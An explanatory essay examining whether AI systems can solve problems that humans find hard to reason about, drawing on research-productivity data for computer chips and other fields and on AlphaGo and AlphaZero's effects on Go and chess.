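# Whether AI can solve problems that humans find hard to reason about, and whether that would speed up technology

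## The argument, and what makes a problem hard for people

Researchers answer some questions within months and leave others open for decades. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have recently settled a few of the long-open ones, mostly in mathematics. These results bear on an old suspicion that some questions stay open because human minds are poorly suited to them, not because they are especially deep. If that is right, a solver with different strengths could answer them sooner than we would expect from the history of human research, and technologies that depend on the answers could also arrive sooner.

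A *stalled problem*, in what follows, is a question that able people have worked on for years with little recent progress. *Human difficulty* means how hard a problem is for skilled people, and *AI difficulty* how hard the same problem is for an AI system. The argument has five premises:

1. People have mostly solved the problems that were easy for people.
2. How hard a problem is depends on who or what is trying to solve it.
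3. AI systems differ from people as solvers.
4. Some stalled problems are therefore easier for AI systems than for people.
5. Some of those problems matter to technology.

Differences between AI and people don't by themselves show that AI would find some stalled problems easy. A solver can differ from people simply by being worse at everything, and a stalled problem can be hard for every solver. The claim that some stalled problems are easy for AI therefore needs separate evidence. The claim that solving them would speed up technology does too, since the answer to an old puzzle may have no use.

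The least disputed part of the argument is that people solved the easier problems first. Further progress in a field then takes more research effort, which economists call the *fishing-out effect*. But some problems are open because nobody with the right training has ever spent a week on them. Solving one of these is more evidence that an AI system can work persistently than that its abilities differ in kind from people's. Mathematicians who contribute to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection of open problems estimate how many colleagues have seriously attempted each problem (from 2–4 to 50–100) and how long the person best suited to it would need for an even chance of solving it. These estimates are guesses, but they help distinguish problems that have resisted serious attempts from those that few people have tried.

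How hard a problem is depends on who or what is solving it, and arithmetic shows this most clearly. The software entrepreneur Steve Newman (2025) points out in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that the processor in a cheap smartphone can multiply more pairs of thousand-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. Each multiplication takes a few million trivial steps and is hard only when a person has to do it. Machines have a far smaller lead in chess, which Newman thinks is because people are good at judging positions but not at exploring thousands of lines of play.

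### Five kinds of human difficulty

Some problems are hard for people to solve because there are *too many cases to search*. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Stephen Wolfram describes looking in 2000 for the simplest possible axiom system for logic. The simplest one known used nine NAND operations (NAND, "not both", is a connective that can be used to build all the others). Wolfram had a computer list the possibilities systematically, found a single axiom with six, and proved it correct with an automated theorem prover. He had no idea this axiom existed, and he says he could never have constructed it himself. Speed and a systematic list were enough to find it, without machine learning.

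Others have *too many interacting variables*. How a protein folds depends on how hundreds of its building blocks attract and repel one another at once. Each interaction is ordinary physics, but nobody can hold them all in mind. People usually break a hard problem into parts and solve them one at a time, which doesn't work here.

A problem can also stay open because the *knowledge is split between fields*. In 1972 the mathematician Hugh Montgomery had a formula for the spacing of the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers. He mentioned it in a chance conversation over tea with the physicist Freeman Dyson, who recognised it from mathematics already used to describe energy levels in heavy atomic nuclei.

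A *shared wrong belief* can also make a problem hard. For most of two thousand years, astronomers assumed that heavenly bodies move in circles or combinations of circles. Copernicus moved the Sun to the centre but kept the circles, and Kepler later replaced them with ellipses. *Kepler, Newton, and the true nature of mathematical discovery*, a 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, draws on this history to describe another difficulty. A better theory may at first make worse predictions than the one it will replace, so confirming a correct idea can take decades or longer.

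Finally, some *work is too long or dull to finish*. In Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes searches through a thousand examples where each example needs its own small idea, so no ordinary program can do them. Trying even the obvious approaches takes him a few days, and he usually has something more exciting to do. Tao expects AI tools to change this in particular. He says in Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) that mathematicians, who used to study one problem at a time, will be able to solve thousands at once and do statistics on the results.

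### Problems that are hard for any solver

None of this helps when the obstacle lies outside the solver, and the most obvious such obstacle is missing data. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan lists tasks that people cannot do and, as far as anyone knows, machines cannot do either: deciphering the remaining unread ancient scripts, predicting stock prices, and picking hit songs. If the surviving texts in a script do not contain enough information to determine how to read it, more intelligence will not help. Whether they contain enough is often unclear until someone deciphers the script, so a stalled problem can seem to lack data but turn out to be one that people found hard to reason about.

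The other obstacle is that some processes have no shortcut, which Wolfram calls *computational irreducibility*. Even if someone knows the exact rules by which an irreducible system changes, no formula can tell them directly what it will do after a million steps. The only way to find out is to work through the steps, which takes about as much computation as the system itself performs, so a cleverer solver has no advantage.

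Wolfram tested this on a cellular automaton, a row of cells that changes step by step under a fixed rule. He trained a neural network with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples, then gave it the first part of new runs to continue. The network mostly got simple behaviour right, but it got complicated behaviour only vaguely right, and its small errors grew. One small network is weak evidence about AI in general. Wolfram's broader argument depends on his own conjecture that the computations in nature, brains and machines are at most equivalent in sophistication.

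Wolfram also says that every irreducible system contains endless *pockets of reducibility*, aspects that a limited computation can predict, and that science has always worked within those pockets. AI may be good at finding new ones. So irreducibility rules out a machine that solves all of science, which is what Wolfram set out to show, but any particular stalled problem may still have a short answer that people have missed.

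### How AI systems differ from people

The best-known claim about this difference is *Moravec's paradox*. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests much more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. He argued that natural selection had been improving the brain's machinery for perception and movement for a very long time, whereas abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. On this view, abstract thought seems hard because people have not yet evolved to do it well.

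In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil refines this explanation. He argues that natural selection will have honed a skill only if the skill is old and being better at it made a real difference to survival and reproduction. Perception meets both conditions. The reasoning used in research is recent and has probably faced little direct selection. Erdil sees a sign of this in the gap between typical and outstanding researchers. Some mathematicians may well be ten times as productive as others, whereas nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as their neighbour's. He therefore expected AI to take over the abstract parts of mathematics and science early, and so far that forecast looks right.

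Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. He says that nobody has tested it and that it seems true only because of which tasks AI researchers find interesting. Nobody discusses tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as measuring the brightness of an image, and serious researchers avoid tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. Leaving out both groups creates a strong negative correlation between how hard the remaining tasks are for people and how hard they are for machines. The paradox has also failed as a forecast, since computer vision was a standard example of what machines could not do until deep learning changed that around 2012.

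This criticism of the paradox seems right. The argument about stalled problems can survive it, though, because that argument requires only that some problems that are hard for people be less hard for AI. Narayanan would doubt even that for open-ended research. He suspects that AI systems face the same limits there as human reasoning, such as the stock of available knowledge and the lack of quick, reliable feedback on whether an argument is good.

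In Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe more specific advantages an AI system could have over human researchers. They note that people do science with a general reasoning ability that evolved for survival, whereas developers could train an AI system for research itself. Such a system could spend the equivalent of a million years learning an area of mathematics that is only five years old. It could also be expert in many fields, carry insights from one to another, and work on a single problem for the equivalent of thousands of consecutive human lifetimes. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress within a decade is more likely than not.

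MacAskill and Moorhouse were describing future systems, but some of the abilities they listed now exist. According to Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics*, AI models in 2026 have larger working memories than people, know more about more subjects than any one person and work faster, though true novelty is still largely beyond them. Those strengths match most of the kinds of human difficulty fairly well. The exception is wrong beliefs that people share, because a language model learns from text that people wrote, including those beliefs, and neither breadth nor stamina would obviously correct them.

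AI systems also vary less than people in how they solve problems. Litt notes that mathematicians differ so much in approach that he has proved theorems that colleagues he rates far above himself have not, while the few leading models tend to solve the same problems as each other. Zihao Wang, Insulla and Montanari (2026) measured a similar difference in *Investigating Human–AI Discrepancies via Multiple-Solution Problems*. They gave people and three AI models 100 puzzles, each with three to eight correct answers, and recorded which correct answer each solver chose. On a scale from 0 (always the same answer) to 1 (all correct answers equally often), people averaged 0.82 and the models between 0.29 and 0.48.

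### Reachable in principle, and ideas nobody has

One objection would defeat the argument at the outset: a person with pen, paper and a computer can carry out any procedure that a machine can. Given enough time, people could therefore learn or compute anything computable, and AI could solve no problem that they couldn't. The pseudonymous writer DragonGod started a long debate about this on the forum LessWrong. Those defending the objection claimed that people are "universal learners" and that there is no level of ability above universality. On this view, some concepts are too large for human working memory, but notes and software get around that limit.

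Most people who replied accepted the principle but denied that it settles much. One commenter wrote that any computer can do any task given unlimited time and memory, "but that's not how real life works". Another asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner, since plenty of people would never invent quantum physics even with eternal youth and a laptop. One participant on the universalist side conceded that an AI system might finish in reasonable time what would take human mathematicians or scientists centuries, but maintained that this gap was still smaller than the one between chimpanzees and people. Even if that is true, the concession is enough to support the claim that AI would speed up technology, because people alive today would not otherwise have a result that humans would reach only in 2300.

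The debate also tends to confuse two kinds of idea that people lack. One is the *unavailable idea*, which people could understand but no existing group of researchers is likely to propose. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles and colleagues (2026) call an idea available if many researchers are well placed to come up with it given their past work, and unavailable if it needs a combination of concepts, methods or intuitions that existing lines of research rarely contain. Random recombination produces ideas that are unavailable but incoherent. According to Artiles and colleagues, language models asked for something new tend instead to blend fashionable concepts into coherent proposals that somebody would have made anyway.

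An *incomprehensible idea* is one that people could not grasp even if someone presented it to them. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) ask whether language models already contain something similar, in the form of internal distinctions that researchers can locate, measure and manipulate without having a human concept for what they represent. They give a formal counting argument that finite descriptions in human language can pick out only some of the properties that an idealised space of internal states could have, which leaves possible distinctions that no description captures. They acknowledge that whether any trained model uses such a distinction is an empirical question.

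The argument about stalled problems only requires AI to produce ideas that people wouldn't come up with themselves, not ideas they couldn't understand. Ideas people can understand are probably more useful, since people can build on them. Actual results may fall between these two kinds. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports a talk in which Tao spoke of proofs 100,000 lines long. AI systems can check very long proofs rigorously, but people have trouble evaluating and explaining them. A person could follow any single line of such a proof and still not understand why the theorem is true.

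### A toy model

Nobody knows how many unsolved problems might be easy for AI, but a small model illustrates what the number would depend on. The model is not based on data.

Suppose every problem has a human difficulty $X$ and an AI difficulty $Y$. Both follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is $r$. The human and AI rankings of problems by difficulty are identical at $r = 1$ and unrelated at $r = 0$. Suppose also that people have solved every problem of below-average human difficulty ($X < 0$) and no others. What share of the unsolved problems is of below-average difficulty for AI ($Y < 0$)?

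Write $Y = rX + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,Z$, where $Z$ is another standard normal variable, independent of $X$. Plotted with $X$ on one axis and $Z$ on the other, the problems form a round cloud, equally dense in every direction, so the share of them inside any wedge with its point at the centre depends only on the wedge's angle. The unsolved problems fill the half of the plane where $X > 0$, an angle of $\pi$. Those that also have $Y < 0$ fill a wedge of angle $\arccos(r)$. The share is therefore

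$$\frac{\arccos(r)}{\pi},$$

which is 50% at $r = 0$, 33% at $r = 0.5$ and 14% at $r = 0.9$. Even when the two difficulties match closely, about one unsolved problem in seven is on the easy side for AI.

Researchers have measured correlations of this sort on tasks much simpler than stalled problems, and the results vary widely. The match is close on software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR, reports that the logarithm of the time a person needs accounts for about 80% of the variation in models' success rates, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.89 in size. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates human completion times from difficulty inferred from models' performance, and finds that this works reasonably well. The match is weaker on the *New York Times* word puzzle Spelling Bee, where *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction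 and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rank correlation between human difficulty and models' miss rates at only 0.28 to 0.42. That correlation barely changed with model size among four models of the same family. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) finds that larger models' estimates of how hard test questions are converge with one another but differ from students' experience.

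Wang and colleagues found both patterns in a single experiment. They measured difficulty by response time for people and by the amount of text generated while reasoning for models. Within one family of puzzles, such as mazes, the average correlation between people and a model was 0.59 to 0.72. Across all five families together it was negative, between −0.51 and −0.32, because the arithmetic puzzles were the hardest family for people and the easiest for every model, while the mazes were hardest for the models. If research problems behave like this, the opportunities for AI will be whole kinds of problem that are hard for people but relatively easy for AI, and within each kind AI systems will struggle with much the same cases as people do. This is at most a hint, because the experiment covered only five families of easy puzzles and used quite different measures of difficulty for people and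 models.

The toy model assumes a lot. It gives each problem a single difficulty for people, though one person who happens to be suited to a problem is enough to solve it. It assumes that people solve problems strictly in order of ease, and ignores luck, fashion and missing instruments. It also sets the limit of AI at average difficulty only to keep the formula short, and the result depends heavily on that choice. Suppose $r$ is still 0.5 but people have solved everything up to two standard deviations above the average. If AI systems can still solve only below-average problems, the share of the remainder they can solve drops from 33% to about 9%. If they can also reach two standard deviations, it rises to about 82%. The relevant value of $r$ is also the one among problems people have not solved, which nobody can measure directly because those problems have no human solving times. Finally,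 the model leaves out whether any of the problems matters to technology.

### Five questions for every case

Actual cases are a better test, but they are easy to misjudge. Litt observes that people often judge a problem's difficulty by looking back at the proof, and that once a model has found one, it is tempting to say the problem was never hard. Someone keen on the argument could just as easily say that every success exposed a weakness in human minds. Asking the same questions about every case gives some protection against both.

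1. Why was the problem hard for people? The answer should name a kind of difficulty, or admit that people had mostly neglected the problem.
2. What did the system do differently? More of what people already do, only faster, would still count, but it supports a weaker conclusion than a method or an idea that people had not tried.
3. Can people follow the result?
4. Did others build on it? A single answer closes one question. A *new research route*, meaning a method or connection that others can use on further problems, may open many.
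5. Did any technology come sooner? An experiment or a clinical trial does not get faster because the thinking before it did, and such a *bottleneck* can hold up a technology for years after someone has solved the problem behind it.

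## Computer chips: how much harder human research has become

The number of transistors on a computer chip, the tiny switches that do its computing, has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s. This trend is called Moore's law. Chipmakers treat each doubling as a target and pay researchers to reach it, so their spending shows how much each doubling cost. Chips are therefore a good test of the premise that people have mostly solved the problems that were easy for people. If they have, each doubling should have taken more work than the one before.

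The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that keeping Moore's law going took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971. The version published in 2020 has the same headline figure.

### Measuring research productivity

Bloom and colleagues start from an identity:

$$\text{growth rate} = \text{research productivity} \times \text{number of researchers}.$$

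*Research productivity* is the rate of progress in a field divided by the research effort spent on it. Many models of economic growth assume that it stays constant. If it had, 18 times as many researchers would have made chip density grow 18 times as fast.

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment around the world, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with at least a bachelor's degree. The result is roughly the number of graduates the money could have hired. This partly adjusts for talent, because if firms hire the best researchers first and pay later recruits less, each later recruit adds less to the estimate.

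The calculation itself is short. Doubling every two years is a continuous growth rate of $\ln 2 / 2 \approx 0.35$, or 35% a year. With research effort in 1971 set to 1, research productivity was

$$\frac{0.35}{1} = 0.35 \text{ in 1971} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{0.35}{18} \approx 0.019 \text{ in 2014}.$$

Research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold in 43 years. The average decline was just under 7% a year, which halved productivity about every ten years.

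Bloom and colleagues treat the growth rate as constant, so the whole decline in research productivity comes from the rise in effort. The size of the decline depends on which spending counts as chip research. Their lowest estimate, which weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, was still a large decline, at 8-fold. Their highest estimate for the industry was 26-fold. Intel's spending alone would give a 347-fold decline, but mostly because Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971. The main risk is leaving out early firms that later disappeared, which would make the early effort look too small. Bloom and colleagues tried to avoid this by including companies such as Fairchild.

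Chip research has become harder in the sense that each doubling of density takes more researchers. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to using exponential growth as the automatic benchmark, since doubling an already enormous density naturally takes more people than doubling a small one. Doubling every two years for 43 years multiplies density about three million times, so the average researcher in 2014 was adding some 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip each year as the average researcher in 1971. By that standard, research became vastly more productive. Bloom and colleagues accept part of this point and say a more accurate title for their paper might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Their measure makes sense if each doubling benefits users about as much as the last, which is roughly what economists assume when they define an idea as something that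 raises productivity by a fixed percentage.

The chip record also gives the premise less support than it first appears to. Engineers in 1971 couldn't have worked on the problems of making a 2014 chip, because those problems arose only once earlier ones had been solved. They weren't choosing the easy problems from a pool and leaving the hard ones, so the rising cost of chip research doesn't imply a backlog of problems that engineers tried, found too hard and abandoned.

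### Crops, medicine and the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues repeated the exercise in several other fields. A selection of their results follows.

| Field and period | Rise in research effort | Change in research productivity |
|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only, 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection, 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
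| New drugs approved in the US, 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Breast cancer, clinical trials, 1975–2006 | 16-fold | fell 23-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials, 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| Whole US economy, since the 1930s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |

The cotton result is an exception, and it depends on how research effort is defined. If effort includes only seed research, research productivity in cotton fell almost 4-fold.

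The medical figures are rougher than the others. Bloom and colleagues couldn't easily get spending by disease, so for cancer and heart disease they measured effort by the number of published papers or clinical trials. They measured results by years of life saved, which depend on many things besides research. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one year in 2006. Cancer research productivity had risen substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, which led Bloom and colleagues to suggest that in some areas ideas may get easier to find before they get harder. An AI system that opened a new research route might have a similar effect on a field that had slowed down.

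Across the whole economy, research effort rose 23-fold while productivity growth slowed somewhat, so research productivity halved about every 13 years. The economy-wide figure matters because research productivity could fall in every field and still hold steady overall if progress came from starting new fields. Semiconductors took over from older technologies as a source of growth, and gene editing may do the same. Bloom and colleagues also studied companies listed on the US stock market, using growth in sales, employment and market value as signs of new ideas, and found that research productivity fell by about 9% a year on average.

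Of the fields Bloom and colleagues compared in which research productivity is falling, chips have the mildest diminishing returns. They assume research productivity is proportional to $A^{-\beta}$, where $A$ is the level a technology has reached and $\beta$ measures how quickly further progress gets harder. They estimate $\beta$ by dividing the rate at which research productivity falls by the rate at which the technology improves, which gives $6.8/35 \approx 0.2$ for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy.

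These values mean that each doubling of chip density raised the research effort needed for the next doubling by only about 14%. Over about 21 doublings, that compounds to the 18-fold increase. For the whole economy, each doubling of productivity multiplied the effort needed to keep growing at the same rate by roughly ten. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because chips improved so quickly, and Bloom and colleagues think firms kept paying for the extra research because demand for better chips grew so fast. $\beta$ also matters to forecasts of AI-driven growth, because it determines how soon extra research effort loses its effect.

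### Is it ideas that have become harder to find?

Bloom and colleagues inferred what had happened to ideas from measurements of research effort and growth. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, tried to observe ideas directly, using patents. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records covering every private firm with employees in the United States from 1977 to 2021. This let them measure separately how many patents firms get from their research and how much growth is associated with those patents.

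Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending rose between 1977 and 2017. The ratio fell among publicly listed firms, which earlier studies had often relied on, but those firms hold a shrinking share of patents. Even among listed firms, the ratio rose when only breakthrough patents, or only citations by other firms, were counted. Additional spending also seemed to become more effective. When a firm raised its research spending by 10%, its patents rose by about 2.6% at the start of the period and 4.8% by the 2010s. Fort and colleagues don't claim that the spending caused the whole increase.

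They also found that sales per worker grew faster at firms whose stock of patents grew faster, and that this relationship did not weaken over four decades. The growth left over after accounting for patents did decline. This evidence suggests that firms are as good at finding ideas as they ever were, and that something else has slowed growth.

Much of the disagreement arises because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as a fixed percentage improvement, while Fort and colleagues count patents. Both findings can be true if patents have multiplied while the average patent contributes less to progress. The steady link between patents and growth is evidence against this, though not decisive. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents cover only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas might matter more to growth and be getting scarcer. They also suggest that firms may now benefit less from each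 other's discoveries, which could explain part of the missing growth.

Their criticism applies least to chips. In many industries, sales and productivity depend on competition, regulation and many other things besides ideas, whereas transistor density directly measures technical progress. Even if chip firms' patents per dollar rose, each doubling of density still took far more research than it had in the 1970s. It is much less certain that this result extends to ideas in general. Fort and colleagues also point out that a model with a different $\beta$ for each field and period can fit almost any data, so its good fit is only weak evidence that it is right.

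Researchers also disagree about whether discoveries have become less original. In *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time* (2023), Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported a steep decline in disruptiveness across all the major fields they studied. They counted a work as disruptive if later authors cited it without also citing the earlier work it had drawn on. Holst and colleagues (2024) argued that faulty records had produced much of the trend. If a database lists no references for a paper, it cannot show later authors citing them, so the paper automatically gets the highest possible score, and such records are more common for older papers. Park and colleagues replied that the decline remains after they allow for this. Until the two sides agree on how to treat these records, the decline adds little to the case that research has become harder. Even an undisputed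 decline would have several possible causes, including changes in how researchers cite each other.

### Three explanations, and what each implies for AI

Research productivity could be falling because of the problems, the people working on them, or the institutions that fund them. How much AI would help depends heavily on which of these is the cause.

The first possibility, known as the fishing-out effect, is that researchers have used up the easier discoveries. This explanation is the closest to the argument about stalled problems. If so, an AI system could find easy discoveries that people had missed, but only to the extent that its order of difficulty differs from the human one. If the two orders were the same, using AI would be like adding more researchers while discoveries kept getting harder. That could still speed up progress a great deal for a while, especially in a field such as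 chips, where the difficulty rises slowly, but it would not restore the earlier level of research productivity.

Extra researchers may also duplicate each other's work. As a check on their results, Bloom and colleagues considered a case in which the output of ideas rises with research effort to the power 0.75. Ten times as many researchers would then produce only about 5.6 times as many ideas. The duplication could be worse with AI systems, since the leading models tend to solve the same problems. Some of the remaining problems in chips may also be hard for any solver. Transistors are made of atoms, so they can't shrink indefinitely. Automated search has produced radio chips with layouts unlike those of human engineers, but arranging a circuit is a different task from making its parts smaller.

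Another explanation is the *burden of knowledge*, the growing amount a person must learn before they can add anything new to a field. Benjamin Jones (2009), a different economist from the Charles Jones who worked with Bloom, found that inventors were getting their first patent at a later age, becoming more specialised and working in larger teams. He argued that because each generation has more to learn, people start later, learn a narrower area and depend on others for the rest.

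If chip research has become harder mainly because there is more to learn, AI should help directly, even if it struggles with the same problems as people do. Every new chip engineer has to spend years learning what the previous generation knew, whereas a developer can train a model once and then run many copies with the same knowledge of physics, chemistry and circuit design. The gain should be largest where the relevant knowledge is written down but scattered across fields. Chipmaking may benefit less because firms keep much of their practical knowledge secret, so it may not be available for training models.

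The burden of knowledge and the fishing-out effect can occur together, and both raise the research effort needed for a given amount of progress, so the spending figures can't show how much each contributes. The average researcher may also have become less able as research has drawn in more people. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), cited by Fort and colleagues, show that this can lower research productivity across the economy, but only temporarily. The wage adjustment used by Bloom and colleagues should remove some of this effect. Running more copies of the same AI system would avoid it, because every copy is equally able.

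The remaining explanation is that institutions and incentives have changed. Bloom and colleagues mention that established firms may be spending more on "defensive" research to protect their market position, or that cuts in basic research may have left applied researchers with less to build on. Jerry Coughter, writing for the innovation-policy organisation SSTI, lists other possible causes, including growing market concentration and a decline in the rate at which new firms replace old ones. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. Fort and colleagues' results fit these explanations best, since they found that growth had weakened for reasons other than firms' own patenting.

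Knowing more than humans and finding different problems hard would not help AI much with problems of this kind. A firm that uses research to keep competitors out could use AI to do so more cheaply, and a discovery that nobody will develop stays unused whether a human or an AI made it. The shortage of basic research is a partial exception, because AI might make some of it cheaper.

Institutional problems probably explain less of the extra research spending in chips than in other fields. Firms may have duplicated one another's research, which would account for some of it. But the industry kept doubling transistor density and selling the results for more than four decades, so new ideas were clearly reaching the market.

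## Go and chess: good moves that people had not found

Board games are a better test of whether people overlook good ideas than the history of computer chips, which can't settle the question because the problems engineers faced changed as the chips did. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and each tries to surround more of the board. Rulebooks from the sixth century describe the modern game, records of skilled players' games go back more than 400 years, and everyone agrees on what counts as winning. If an AI system finds a strong move that these players never considered, it is a move they could have played all along.

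Go is hard for people mainly because there are too many cases to search. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, puts the number of ways to play the first seven moves at about 94 quadrillion. Players rely instead on judgement and on rules of thumb they learn from stronger players, so a shared wrong belief can last a long time. In 1996 the celebrated player Go Seigen criticised one reply in a common opening. Professionals stopped playing it soon afterwards, although it had been growing more popular and had a respectable win record.

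### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players, by four games to one in March 2016. Hassabis (2016) wrote in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge* that the win came a decade earlier than many people had predicted.

AlphaGo and its successor AlphaZero, which also plays chess, combine trained neural networks with search. AlphaZero's network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move, reflecting how promising it seems, and an estimate of who will win. The search explores possible continuations, starting with the moves the network rates highly. It uses the network to evaluate the positions it reaches and spends more time on the lines with better evaluations.

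AlphaZero uses the same search in training, when it plays against itself. The training procedure adjusts the network so that its move probabilities are closer to those the search produced and its forecasts are closer to the actual results. Over many games, the network learns to recognise immediately what it previously needed a search to find.

The first AlphaGo also learned from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, a later version, started with only the rules. According to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, it won 89 games to 11 against an earlier version that had just beaten the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0. AlphaGo Zero had never seen a human game, so it couldn't have picked up people's shared mistakes from one, as a language model can from what people wrote.

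### Move 37

AlphaGo's most famous move was the 37th of its second game against Lee. It was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone to press it towards the edge of the board. Players usually claim territory along the third and fourth lines from the edge. *Seoul · 2016-03-10 Game 2 · Move 37 AlphaGo vs. Lee Sedol* explains that AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which, according to conventional theory, gave up too much territory between the stone and the edge. One commentator thought the move was a mistake. Google Arts & Culture recounts that another checked his screens for an error and then called it "an original move".

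According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (2022), AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, but chose it because its search favoured the move. In the terms used earlier, move 37 was an unavailable idea, not an incomprehensible one. Experts soon came to admire it, though almost none would have played it.

Google Arts & Culture says the move was critical to AlphaGo's win. An AlphaGo researcher interviewed by the University of Toronto was more cautious, saying that it is generally hard in Go to tell which moves are decisive. In the researcher's account of the fourth game, which Lee won, the turning point seems to have been Lee's move 78. AlphaGo had also given that move about a one in ten thousand chance of being played.

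### Did human players improve?

In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues looked for an effect beyond a single brilliant move. They analyzed more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a superhuman program to estimate the player's chance of winning after the move played and after the program's own choice. A smaller gap meant a better move. They counted a move as new if no earlier game in their records had continued that way.

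Professionals made significantly better moves after superhuman programs arrived. They also played new moves more often, and new moves became associated with better play.

Players could have improved just by memorising what the programs recommended. To test this, Shin and colleagues looked separately at moves that differed from the program's recommendation, and found that these had improved too. Copying the program's top recommendation can't explain that, although some players may have memorised its second choice. Human play certainly became somewhat more like the programs' play. *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* describes a replay of 300 years of human games in which agreement between the players and a program similar to AlphaGo Zero rose steeply from 2017.

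The program is probably a better judge of people's moves than any person, though using it to grade them might seem circular, since players who adopted its style would score better whether or not they played better. Beheim reports that no human has exceeded 3,900 on the Elo scale, which predicts results from the difference between two players' ratings, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. A gap that size implies that the best human would win about one game in 1,600.

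The timing suggests that access to a program mattered more than the example AlphaGo had set. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reviews research in which the quality of play stayed roughly level until a free program based on the same technology came out in early 2017. Quality then rose by over half a percentage point within a year, and the gain levelled off at about two points in less than two years. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones. In a natural experiment, Go players serving in the Korean army, who had no access to the program, did not improve significantly, while their peers outside did. Because the improvement levelled off early, it looks like a *one-off gain*, a jump in knowledge that ends when a fixed stock of newly solvable problems is used up.

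Go programs changed how people open the game less than many players expected. Beheim analysed 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024, tracking the mix of first and second moves. The mix changed sharply in 2018, but the pace of change soon fell back to its pre-AlphaGo level. Players had changed their openings far more in the early twentieth century. Beheim also compared the first 50 moves of a sample of games and found no new cluster of openings after 2016.

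Programs that taught themselves Go rediscovered many of the openings people already played, which doesn't support Ke Jie's statement after his defeat that "computers tell us that humans are completely wrong". In chess, AlphaZero also came to choose many of the usual human first moves.

These results fit with those of Shin and colleagues, because a player can begin with a familiar opening and still play better and more original moves later. A count of first and second moves would not include Move 37, for example. Over centuries, players seem to have found the main ways to begin a game of Go but missed many good moves that could follow.

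### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Go players could use a program to analyze a particular position, but it gave them only a move and a probable result, not a general idea they could use in other positions. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such ideas from AlphaZero's chess network without knowing in advance what they were.

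The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, one somewhat stronger than the other, chose different moves. Selecting these positions helped them focus on things AlphaZero had learned late in training. For each position, they compared the line of play the search had chosen with worse lines it had rejected.

They then looked for a concept that might explain the choice. The network represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. Write $z_t^{+}$ for the list after $t$ moves of the chosen line and $z_t^{-}$ for the list after $t$ moves of a rejected one. A concept is a list of weights $v$, most of them zero, such that

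$$v \cdot z_t^{+} \ge v \cdot z_t^{-} \quad \text{at every step } t.$$

In other words, the concept is at least as strongly present at each step of the line AlphaZero chose as at the same step of the line it rejected. For a concept that AlphaZero avoids, the inequality is reversed.

Many of the concepts found in this way applied to only one position or were already familiar, so Schut and colleagues filtered them twice. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same move as the final version in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. They kept the concept only if the early version learned more from these positions than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.

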